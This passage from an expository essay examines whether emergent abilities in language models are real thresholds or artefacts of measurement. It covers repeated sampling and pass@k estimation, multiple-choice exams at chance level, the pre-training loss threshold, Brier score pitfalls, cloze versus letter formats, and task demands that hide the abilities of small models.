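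On five of the eight tasks, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. The plot of log(−log PU) against log N, which should be a straight line sloping downwards, became steeper as the models grew. The researchers call this accelerated emergence. The improvement is still smooth, but extending the straight line from the small models gives too low a forecast for the large ones.

A popular explanation for emergence is that hard tasks need several steps of reasoning, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this would bend the line the other way. If each step i has the success rate exp(−c_i N^(−a_i)), the rate for the whole chain is the product, and

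$$\log(-\log \mathrm{PU}) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-a_i}$$

This is a convex function of log N, so the line flattens as N grows. The steps that improve quickly account for most of the early gain, and the slowest step limits later gains. For example, if two steps have −ln PU equal to 8N^(−0.5) and 2N^(−0.1), where N counts multiples of the smallest size, the first hundredfold increase in size divides the total by 4.9, and the next divides it by only 2.4. If all the steps improve at the same rate, the line stays straight.

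The theorem concerns the double-logarithmic plot. On an ordinary plot, performance on a task with many steps can still look flat and then rise steeply, for the same reason as on a long sum. If each step follows the law, the theorem rules out multi-step reasoning as a cause of accelerated emergence, but such reasoning could still cause apparent jumps.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits for the same task. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out one computation. If each circuit follows the law and the model does as well as its best circuit, then log(−log PU) follows whichever of several straight lines is lowest at each point. The slope steepens where a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one.

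In a hypothetical example, −ln PU is 10 for circuit A and 40 for circuit B in the smallest model, and each tenfold increase in model size halves A's value and quarters B's.

| Size relative to the smallest | Success of circuit A | Success of circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | 4 in a billion billion |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.0045% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 54% |

A forecast from the first three sizes would give the largest model a score of 29%, but its actual score would be 54%. The rare successes of the smallest model would all come from circuit A, and no feasible amount of sampling would reveal circuit B. It would then be misleading to say the small model has a weak form of the large model's ability, although PassUntil would give it a score above zero.

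Hu and colleagues fitted a formula that blends two circuits to the curves, and it matched better than the single law. But a closer match was to be expected, because the blend has four adjustable constants, the law has only two, and there are at most seven points to fit. Nobody looked inside these models for the two circuits, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of the idea superficial.

### Zero successes in 100,000 tries

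On the three remaining tasks, Hu and colleagues could not fit the curve properly because one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples per question. (Their appendix describes only two such tasks, and reports that on a third, called 2-digits, the trend ran the wrong way with size. In 2-digits a minus sign stands for plus. A random two-digit number is right once in 90 tries if the sum has two digits, so the task does not have the zero floor that PassUntil needs.)

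By the rule for zero successes, 100,000 failures on a question rule out a success probability above about 3 in 100,000. If a model fails each of a task's 20 questions 100,000 times, that makes two million failures, and its average success probability on those questions is below about 1.5 in a million. But as with any 20-question test, the model might still be able to solve up to 14% of other questions of the same kind.

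These limits are tight, but they don't prove absence, because the fitted law predicts a success rate above zero at every model size. With the exponent of one third used above, if a model succeeds once in 100,000 tries, one eight times smaller would succeed once in ten billion, which is too rare to distinguish from absence by sampling.

The law also cannot hold for the smallest models. One more eightfold step down in size gives a rate of 1 in 10^20, which is lower than the rate at which Harding and Sharadin's random program UNIFORM would produce a three-token answer. The law therefore predicts that a small enough language model does worse than a program that ignores the question, so a small positive prediction from it is not evidence that a model has the ability.

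### At least one success in k tries

Later researchers usually report repeated sampling as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question with success probability p it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Estimating p from the samples and inserting it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. With p = 0.5, for instance, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two samples contain no, one or two successes with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the inserted estimate averages 0.625. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

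$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. It works only when k is no larger than n.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from models that other organisations had trained. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share that Google's Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. If the model tried 140 such problems once each, it would score zero about 97% of the time. On competition mathematics, Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% to 57%, though short numerical answers leave room for lucky guesses.

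All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B solved some of the problems, although the largest Pythia model has about six times as many parameters. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training text contained too little code. Size alone does not explain the difference, so a zero from a small model is weak evidence that the model is too small.

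With this many samples, scoring errors also start to matter. In Brown and colleagues' sample of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Meta's Llama-3-70B solved every problem but one within 10,000 tries at each, and the answer key for that one was wrong. CodeContests has a larger scoring problem. Brown and colleagues ran known correct Python solutions through the official checks for 122 problems, and for 35 of them some correct solutions failed. Accepting wrong answers is a more serious problem for PassUntil, because a checker that passes one wrong answer in 10,000 would hide any true success rate below that.

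### From n samples to a larger k

Drawing 10,000 samples per question takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to forecast pass@k from fewer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why this is difficult. For any single question, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the share of unsolved questions across a whole benchmark often falls more slowly, as a power of k. They prove that, for large k, this happens when enough questions have success probabilities close to zero. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 tries and 1% after 99. The forecast therefore depends on questions whose success probabilities are below one over the number of samples, which is too low to measure individually.

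In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the questions' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two constants. They choose the constants that best fit the observed success counts, and they spend extra samples on the questions with the fewest successes so far. In their tests, this method predicted pass@k more accurately than earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the questions.

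Kazdan and colleagues assume that every question has a success probability above zero, which treats an undetected ability as weak rather than absent. Their forecast therefore always approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows. The forecast can be useful for a thousand tries, but it is not evidence that a model would eventually solve the questions it has always failed. Their reference data contain 10,000 samples per question, so they could not check success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

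Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this kind of assumption is generally unavoidable. They treat the questions as random draws from a large pool. If each question is sampled n times, the success counts determine pass@k for k up to n, but usually not for larger k, however many questions the test has. With one sample per question, for example, we cannot distinguish a model with a 10% chance of solving each question from one that always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest. After 100 tries per question, the first model would have solved nearly all of them and the second still only 10%.

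They measured how much this matters with the 10,000-sample data from Brown and colleagues. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, 16 samples per problem would put the unsolved share after 1,000 tries between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 samples, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%. The beta distribution did badly on GSM8K, where it put the unsolved share after 1,000 tries at about 1 in 100,000, while the data suggest about 2 in 1,000. Nearly all of that share comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 tries. It solved each of the other problems more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve with two constants can't account for a single outlier.

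On CodeContests, the same model failed all 10,000 tries on 87 of 140 problems. Singh and Singh do not infer that its chance of success on those problems is exactly zero. Treating it as zero gives an estimate that 71.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 tries. Their alternative adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's results, which lowers the estimate to 67.8%. The choice of method matters little for a forecast of 1,000 tries, but it would almost entirely determine a forecast for a million, and the data cannot show which method is right.

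Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that plain sampling may need about a million samples to measure a probability near 1 in 100,000 reliably. Their method has the model write many answers in parallel and pauses it at intervals to copy promising partial answers, drop some of the others, and adjust the weight of each so that the final estimate stays unbiased. They tested it on rare unsafe outputs. In principle it would also work for rare correct answers to a puzzle, but it saves samples only if a partial answer gives some sign of whether it will turn out correct.

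## Multiple-choice exams at chance level

PassUntil works only on tests where guessing scores zero, so it cannot be used on multiple-choice exams. The best known is MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, US history and computer science. Small models score about 25% on it, about what guessing would score.

MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to reliably detect a gain of about one percentage point over guessing, because a guesser's score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. A model that stays at 25% therefore has very little ability to answer these questions in this form, for reasons that still need to be explained.

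### A threshold in the pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch to find out when such scores start to rise above chance. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and all used the same mix of English and Chinese text, way of splitting it into tokens, and network design. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, none larger than 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

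On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start as the pre-training loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. The 6-billion-parameter models are the clearest evidence that the threshold depends on loss rather than size. One trained on 250 billion tokens was still close to chance on MMLU, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance, so the first had enough parameters but too little training.

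Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent from models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. The older definition, in terms of size, follows from it when the amount of training data is fixed. In that case the loss depends on the number of parameters N as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

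where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that data, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it has

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. More training data lowers L∞, and the required size shrinks with it. Take η = 2.2 and, for illustration, α = 1/3. If extra data lowers L∞ from 1.9 to 1.7, the gap η − L∞ widens from 0.3 to 0.5, and a model 4.6 times smaller is enough.

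This is the best evidence so far for a real threshold among results that rest only on models' answers and probabilities. The argument about long sums does not apply to MMLU because each answer is a single letter, so no product of token probabilities holds the score near zero. Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the probability the model gives the correct option. If the cutoff in the scoring rule had caused the jump, this probability should have risen gradually well before accuracy did. On both MMLU and C-Eval, it stayed at chance level and began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy.

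The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, which scores free-text answers by exact match and which Du and colleagues did not rescore with a continuous metric. A model that fails all 1,319 problems could still have a success probability of 0.2%, so the ability GSM8K tests may also be present but too weak to detect.

The figure of 2.2 is also specific to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different training corpora are not directly comparable, so nobody can tell from another developer's loss whether its model has passed the threshold. They did check Meta's LLaMA models, and most of the points from four model sizes again fell on one curve. But the six tests they used were question-answering and commonsense tests, on which scores followed an upward trend. The check therefore supports the link between loss and scores but provides no evidence about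 a threshold.

### What the Brier score rewards

One continuous metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, falling while accuracy was still flat. This looks like the gradual progress that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would expect. But Du and colleagues object that a model can improve its Brier score without learning to tell right options from wrong ones, an objection that also applies to LaMDA's Brier scores.

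Two hypothetical models ignore the question and choose among four options. One always gives A a probability of 100%, so its squared error is 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. The other gives every option 25%, so its squared error is always 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The table adds two imaginary models that do use the question.

| Behaviour on four-option questions | Accuracy | Average probability on the correct option | Brier score |
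|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 25% on every option | 25% (choosing at random) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always certain, and right on 40% of questions | 40% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Always 40% on the correct option and 20% on each other option | 100% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the guessing level and count only scores below it as real improvement. Their models never scored below 0.75 before the threshold. Scores below 0.75 do show improvement, but the third row shows that a model scoring above 0.75 is not necessarily guessing. A model that is always certain must answer 62.5% of the questions correctly just to match one that spreads its probability evenly. The average probability on the correct option avoids this problem, since it is 0.25 for both of the models that ignore the question. The case for a threshold rests on that measure and on accuracy.

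Du and colleagues also re-examined the Brier curves in which the jumps in LaMDA's scores had disappeared. They infer that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options, because one of the smallest model's scores is otherwise implausibly low. On that assumption, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four, and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest model beat those figures. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models improving from worse than guessing towards the guessing level.

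### Right answers without the right letter

To answer an MMLU question correctly, a model has to pick the right answer and match it to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this matching step symbol binding, and shows that some models change their answer when the order of the options changes. If small models have some of the knowledge but fail at the matching, their MMLU scores understate that knowledge.

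Researchers can ask the same questions without letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compares two formats using questions such as what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the researcher compares the model's probabilities for the four letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The researcher puts each answer after it in turn and finds the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. For MMLU, Gu and colleagues divide the logarithm of each probability by the answer's length in characters, to avoid penalising long answers.

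During training, OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU score in the letter format stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its score in the cloze format was already above chance. The letter score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the weakest 8 of 15 models scored near chance in the letter format but above chance in the cloze format.

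Gu and colleagues report each model's better result. Some of their MMLU scores are below.

| Model | MMLU score | Better format |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.1% | cloze |
| OLMo-1B | 33.4% | cloze |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4% | letters |
| Pythia-6.7B | 37.7% | cloze |
| OLMo-7B | 40.5% | cloze |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | letters |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | letters |

Pythia-1B's 31.1% is what a model would score if it solved one question in 12 and guessed the rest. Size again does not predict which format a model does better with. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better with letters, while the original OLMo, with 7 billion, did better with cloze.

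Some of the gain from cloze may not come from knowledge. The correct answers on an exam can be more natural text than the wrong ones, and a model could then beat 25% without using the question. Dividing by length does not correct for this, but dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question does. When Gu and colleagues did this on ARC-Challenge, Pythia-1B still scored 31.4%. With 1,172 questions, that is about five standard errors above chance, so a model with a billion parameters can pick out some correct science answers. Cloze is the worse test for strong models. Llama3-70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge with cloze and 93.7% with letters. One reason is that cloze does not work for options such as "none of the above", which make sense only beside the others.

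Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated the matching step in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with a test that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested could name the colour when there were no letters, so any failure with letters comes from the format. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, but some of the saved copies that passed this test still did poorly on harder exams.

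Performance on the letter format therefore also rises suddenly. If the format explains the flat stretch on MMLU, the jump is a real gain in matching answers with labels, not in knowledge of the exam's subjects. The change is less abrupt inside the model. At step 100,000 the correct letter already ranked first, but only by a small margin, which kept growing with further training.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found where an instruction-tuned version of the finished model selects its answer letter. They ran it on a prompt whose correct answer was B, saved the internal state at layer 24 of 32, and inserted it into a run on the same question with the correct answer at A. The model then answered B. The same layer had this effect on the colour test and on HellaSwag, a much harder test of everyday knowledge, which suggests that one mechanism selects the letter whatever the subject.

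Recent small models still have this problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes how early versions of a 3-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a paragraph containing the correct answer, although they were told to give a single letter. Its developers added training examples that taught the model only to match answers with labels. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later OLMo family, still describes the cloze format as necessary for smaller base models (models with no training after pre-training).

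A continuous metric cannot detect an ability that the letter format hides. If a model has not learned to connect iron with B, its probability for B does not depend on its probability for iron. Its average probability on the correct letter stays at 25%, however well it would do with cloze. So Du and colleagues' flat curve is compatible with models that have some of the knowledge but cannot express it as a letter.

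Two of their other results count against this explanation. GSM8K has no answer letters, and its scores started to rise at the same loss. Du and colleagues describe the prompt format for RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, as similar to MMLU's, but RACE scores rose from the start. They attribute the difference to RACE being easier, because each question comes with an article that contains the answer. If they also scored RACE by letter, their models could use answer letters well before the threshold. I still think the question is open, because running their saved models on MMLU in the cloze format would test it much more directly than comparing different exams.

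### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average of 25% could also hide improvement on some questions and decline on others, as in Zhao's example of a benchmark with an easy and a hard half. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 56 models from many developers. They sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty, measured by how poorly the models below the threshold did on each question. They placed the threshold by eye at about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, which a 7-billion-parameter model reaches after about 750 billion tokens.

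Below the threshold, performance on the easiest questions rose with scale and then fell, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered. These trends roughly cancelled out in the overall score, which started to climb at about the scale where performance on the easiest questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks.

For the hard questions, they suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. One of their examples asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is D, "cold to hot without external energy", and small models gave it an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to C, "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "not" in it. But they also gave 0.29 to B, "cold to hot ever", and overlooking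 the "not" wouldn't lead to that answer, so the example doesn't support the explanation very well.

Wu and Lo call a question easy when small models give its correct option a high probability, but a habit the models share could produce that probability even if they don't know the answer. In their example of an easy question, about public support for the Social Security Act in 1935, the average probabilities for options A to D were 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, and A was correct. A preference for letters near the start of the alphabet would give the same pattern. If that preference grew stronger with scale, models would seem to improve on questions whose answer is A and decline on questions whose answer is D, while their average score stayed at chance. Shuffling the options would show how much of the effect comes from letter preference.

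Their measure is also sensitive to confidence. It squares the probability that the model does not assign to the correct option, then adds a minus sign so that higher is better. A model that is always certain of A averages −0.75, while one that gives every option 25% scores −0.56, so here too a model can improve its score by becoming less confident.

Cancellation shows that models change below the threshold even though the average score does not. The threshold remains on MMLU and on BIG-Bench's arithmetic task, where the overall score still rose sharply under Wu and Lo's continuous metric. The curve became smooth only on a Persian question-answering task.

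### Probability on the wrong options

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends as much on the probabilities of the wrong options as on that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct letter a probability of 2% and the other three letters 3%, 2% and 1%, with the rest going to tokens that are not options. A larger model gives the correct letter 20% and the others 30%, 20% and 10%. The probability of the correct letter has risen tenfold, so the loss on it has fallen steeply. But the larger model has only learned that a letter comes next, not which letter is correct. Both models choose the same wrong letter, and both give the correct letter a quarter of the total probability on the four options.

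The losses on LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks followed this pattern, which has also appeared elsewhere. Mengzhou Xia and others reported in 2023 that the loss on correct options falls smoothly across almost all of BIG-Bench, but Du and colleagues point out that the loss on wrong options also fell until the end of training. Accuracy depends on both losses, so forecasting it requires the loss on wrong options as well.

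A better measure divides the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and others to the work on GPT-3 and LaMDA, found that this share tracks training computation more closely than the Brier score does, according to Wu and Lo. The probabilities of the wrong options explain how the loss on correct answers can improve smoothly while the exam score stays flat. Du and colleagues compare their probabilities with a 25% guessing level, which implies that the probabilities add up to 1 over the four options. If so, their measure already takes the wrong options into account, and since it was flat as well, the wrong options do not explain away the threshold they found.

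### Forecasts from small training runs

A flat score shows no trend to extrapolate, so Wu and Lo fit separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models below the threshold where accuracy starts to rise. They extend both curves, average them, and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU this method predicted the rise, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But they chose a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions after seeing results for both groups across the whole range of models. A fair test would fix those choices before anyone trained the larger models.

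Later work suggests that performance on individual benchmarks is hard to forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a review of the field, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite Lourie's 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They add that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues forecast the pre-training loss, which is easier to forecast, but even this requires tuning small models far more than is usual. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many different training settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results to forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million. They could see no scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per model size. They could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. About 8% of random settings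 brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a model with 134 million.

A researcher who tries only a few training settings at each model size will probably leave the small models further from their best loss than the large ones. If an ability appears at a fixed loss, those small models will fail a test that better-tuned models of the same size might pass, and the ability will seem to need more parameters than it does.

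Lourie and colleagues also rely on loss tracking ability, as it does in Du and colleagues' curves. Models trained on the same data to equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even if nobody can predict those abilities in advance. Lourie and colleagues confirmed this on tests that already give a signal in small models, such as the easier half of ARC, so their check does not cover exams on which small models score at chance.

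The shared curve suggests that a developer could find the threshold for those exams with less computation by training a small model for much longer than usual. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about an eighteenth of the computation used for their 32-billion-parameter model, and its MMLU score also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. A developer could have used it to predict roughly the loss at which the larger model would begin to score above chance, though not how high it would eventually score. The method fails if the developer changes the training text between the small run and the large one, because the same loss then no longer implies the same abilities.

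## Small models asked in simpler ways

The letter format of multiple-choice exams can mask an ability, and psychologists who study children have long dealt with the same general problem. A child may have the ability being tested but fail because she misunderstood the question, forgot part of it or could not hold back a tempting response. Psychologists call the extra things a test requires, such as memory and self-control, task demands. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, but they can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would not detect the nouns they know.

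Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models. (This is Jennifer Hu, not the Hu of PassUntil.) They separate task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the sums in a story adds a demand without changing the arithmetic. They expected demands to lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. The demand gap, the difference in score between a simple and a demanding test of the same ability, should then shrink as models grow.

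### Four abilities, each tested twice

| Ability | Example | Demanding test | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete the grid: 593, 892, 197 / 847, 143, 542 / 122, 527, ? | Write the missing digits | Give them a higher probability than the other options |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Give the correct answer a higher probability than the intuitive one |
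| Word prediction | A passage ending "It almost made up for the lack of coffee" | Name the last word when a prompt asks what comes next | Continue the passage |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Answer which sentence is more correct | Give the correct sentence a higher probability |

Every row of the grid has the same three first digits and the same three last digits, each in a different order. The middle digit stays the same within a row, so the answer is 823. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.

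Choosing the right answer from a list is easier for a model than writing it, because an answer can be more probable than the other options and still too improbable to appear in a sample. If a model gives the right digits a probability of 2% and each wrong option 1%, it chooses correctly but writes the right digits only about once in 50 tries.

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, they measured the gap as a difference in the log probability of the last word. For the other abilities they used log odds, which for an accuracy a are

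$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Measuring the gap in log odds keeps it from shrinking merely because both scores approach 100%. If a small model scores 70% and 50% on the two tests and a large one scores 95% and 90%, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5, but in log odds it falls only from 0.85 to 0.75.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger for all four abilities, but the trend was not statistically significant for reflective reasoning. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat on both reasoning tests. On grammar, it was flat for both Pythia and OLMo, and both families scored close to 50% at every size when a prompt asked them to compare the sentences. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved copies of OLMo 7B from different stages of training. On the grids and on word prediction, the simpler test gave better results earlier in training.

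For the two reasoning abilities, a shrinking gap is weak evidence of masking because guessing produces different scores on the two tests. A model with no ability gets half of the two-way choices right by luck and writes a correct answer perhaps once in a thousand tries, a gap of 6.9 in log odds. A strong model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.8. The gap shrinks even though the weak model had no ability for the test to mask. The grammar tests are a better comparison because guessing gives 50% on both.

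### Asking about a sentence or reading its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of language. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also put the fragment inside a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give each word the same probability in both tests.

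Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every comparison. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when a prompt instructed it to. Direct readings and prompted answers also agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the rule.

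They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a person can correct a grammatical slip given more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its errors reflect its competence. His point is fair when the same prompt is repeated, but it doesn't explain why the same network does better when the researcher changes only the way of asking.

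The direct method requires access to the model's token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison on 1,048 sentence pairs with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers read their probabilities, while those of 70 billion or more did better when prompted. This fits the idea that small models have more grammatical ability than their answers show.

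Another result from Song and colleagues suggests that masking is not a complete explanation. If a prompt only asked a model to report what its probabilities already contain, prompting and comparing probabilities should mostly pick the same sentences. Agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The researchers conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to produce text. If so, a large model that answers correctly where a small one fails has learned something the small one lacks, even if both give the correct sentence a higher probability.

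The pattern persists in recent small models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where the stress falls in a sentence. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test used 282 such pairs, each with stress marked in eight ways, such as capitals and bold type. All 17 models beat chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned, but the smaller ones did much worse when prompted.

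Some larger models instead scored much higher when a prompt showed them both sentences than when their probabilities were compared. Gemma 4 31B got 95.3% right with the prompt. Pasternak suggests that models rarely mark stress unless the user has done so, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them noisy. To test this, he marked the stressed word with random punctuation, which models are even less likely to write. Scores from probabilities fell more than scores from the two-sentence prompt. The prompt now did significantly better in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt wording, up from 5. Reading probabilities therefore has a demand of its own, because it works best on sentences of a kind the model might write.

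### Passing a simpler test by a shortcut

A simpler test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On the reflective reasoning problems, the small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the intuitive one, while the larger models strongly favoured the intuitive answer. Comparing only these two answers makes the small models look like better reasoners. But Hu and Frank report that the small models favoured atypical answers, which this comparison leaves out, much more strongly than either. A slight preference for the correct 1.50 dollars over the intuitive 3 dollars is therefore poor evidence that a model worked out the price of the coat.

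A model can also assign a sentence a low probability for several different reasons. According to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A model could therefore appear to distinguish impossible events from possible ones if the impossible events in the test are also the more unusual ones.

Pasternak looked for shortcuts by removing the context. Without the question about Phil, neither sentence is better than the other, so a model should pick the intended one half the time. The larger models did slightly but significantly better than that, possibly because some words, such as nouns, carry stress more often than others, such as "the", whatever the context. Scores with the context were far higher, so this kind of shortcut explains little of the result.

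Choosing an answer is not always easier for a model than writing one. Hu and Frank cite work in which models wrote correct answers more often than they chose them, perhaps because the designers had picked especially misleading wrong options.

### A fair pair of tests

A gap between two tests can count as evidence of a masked ability only if both tests use the same questions and wrong answers, have the same expected score for guessing, and count successes by the same rule. Both also need a control that detects shortcuts.

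A model might choose "that chair" over "that chairs" only because "chair" is the more common word. A second pair, "those chairs" and "those chair", controls for this, because such a model would get it wrong. If credit requires getting both pairs right, a model that always picks the more common word scores zero, compared with 25% for random guessing.

For the simpler test, the researcher compares the probabilities of the sentences. Suppose that a small model passes on both pairs. For the demanding test, a prompt lists the two sentences of a pair and asks which is better, 1 or 2. The researcher asks twice, swapping the order, and finds these probabilities for the first pair:

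| Position of the correct sentence | Probability of answering "1" | Probability of answering "2" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The model favours "1" both times. Hu and Frank score each order separately and average the results, which gives this model 50%, the same as guessing. Pasternak adds the log probabilities of the two right answers and compares the total with the total for the two wrong ones. This is equivalent to comparing 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 with 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165, so the model passes. The model's tendency to answer "1" to the prompt had hidden its knowledge of grammar. If the second pair gives similar numbers, scoring the orders separately shows a large gap between the tests, and combining them shows none.

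If the model still failed the prompted test under the second rule, it would prefer correct grammar but be unable to use that preference to answer a question. If it failed both tests, the question format would not explain the failure, though some other demand of the tests still might.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many tests of emergent abilities place a few worked examples before the question, and the model has to work out the task from them. This skill is called in-context learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 experiments and attributed apparent emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

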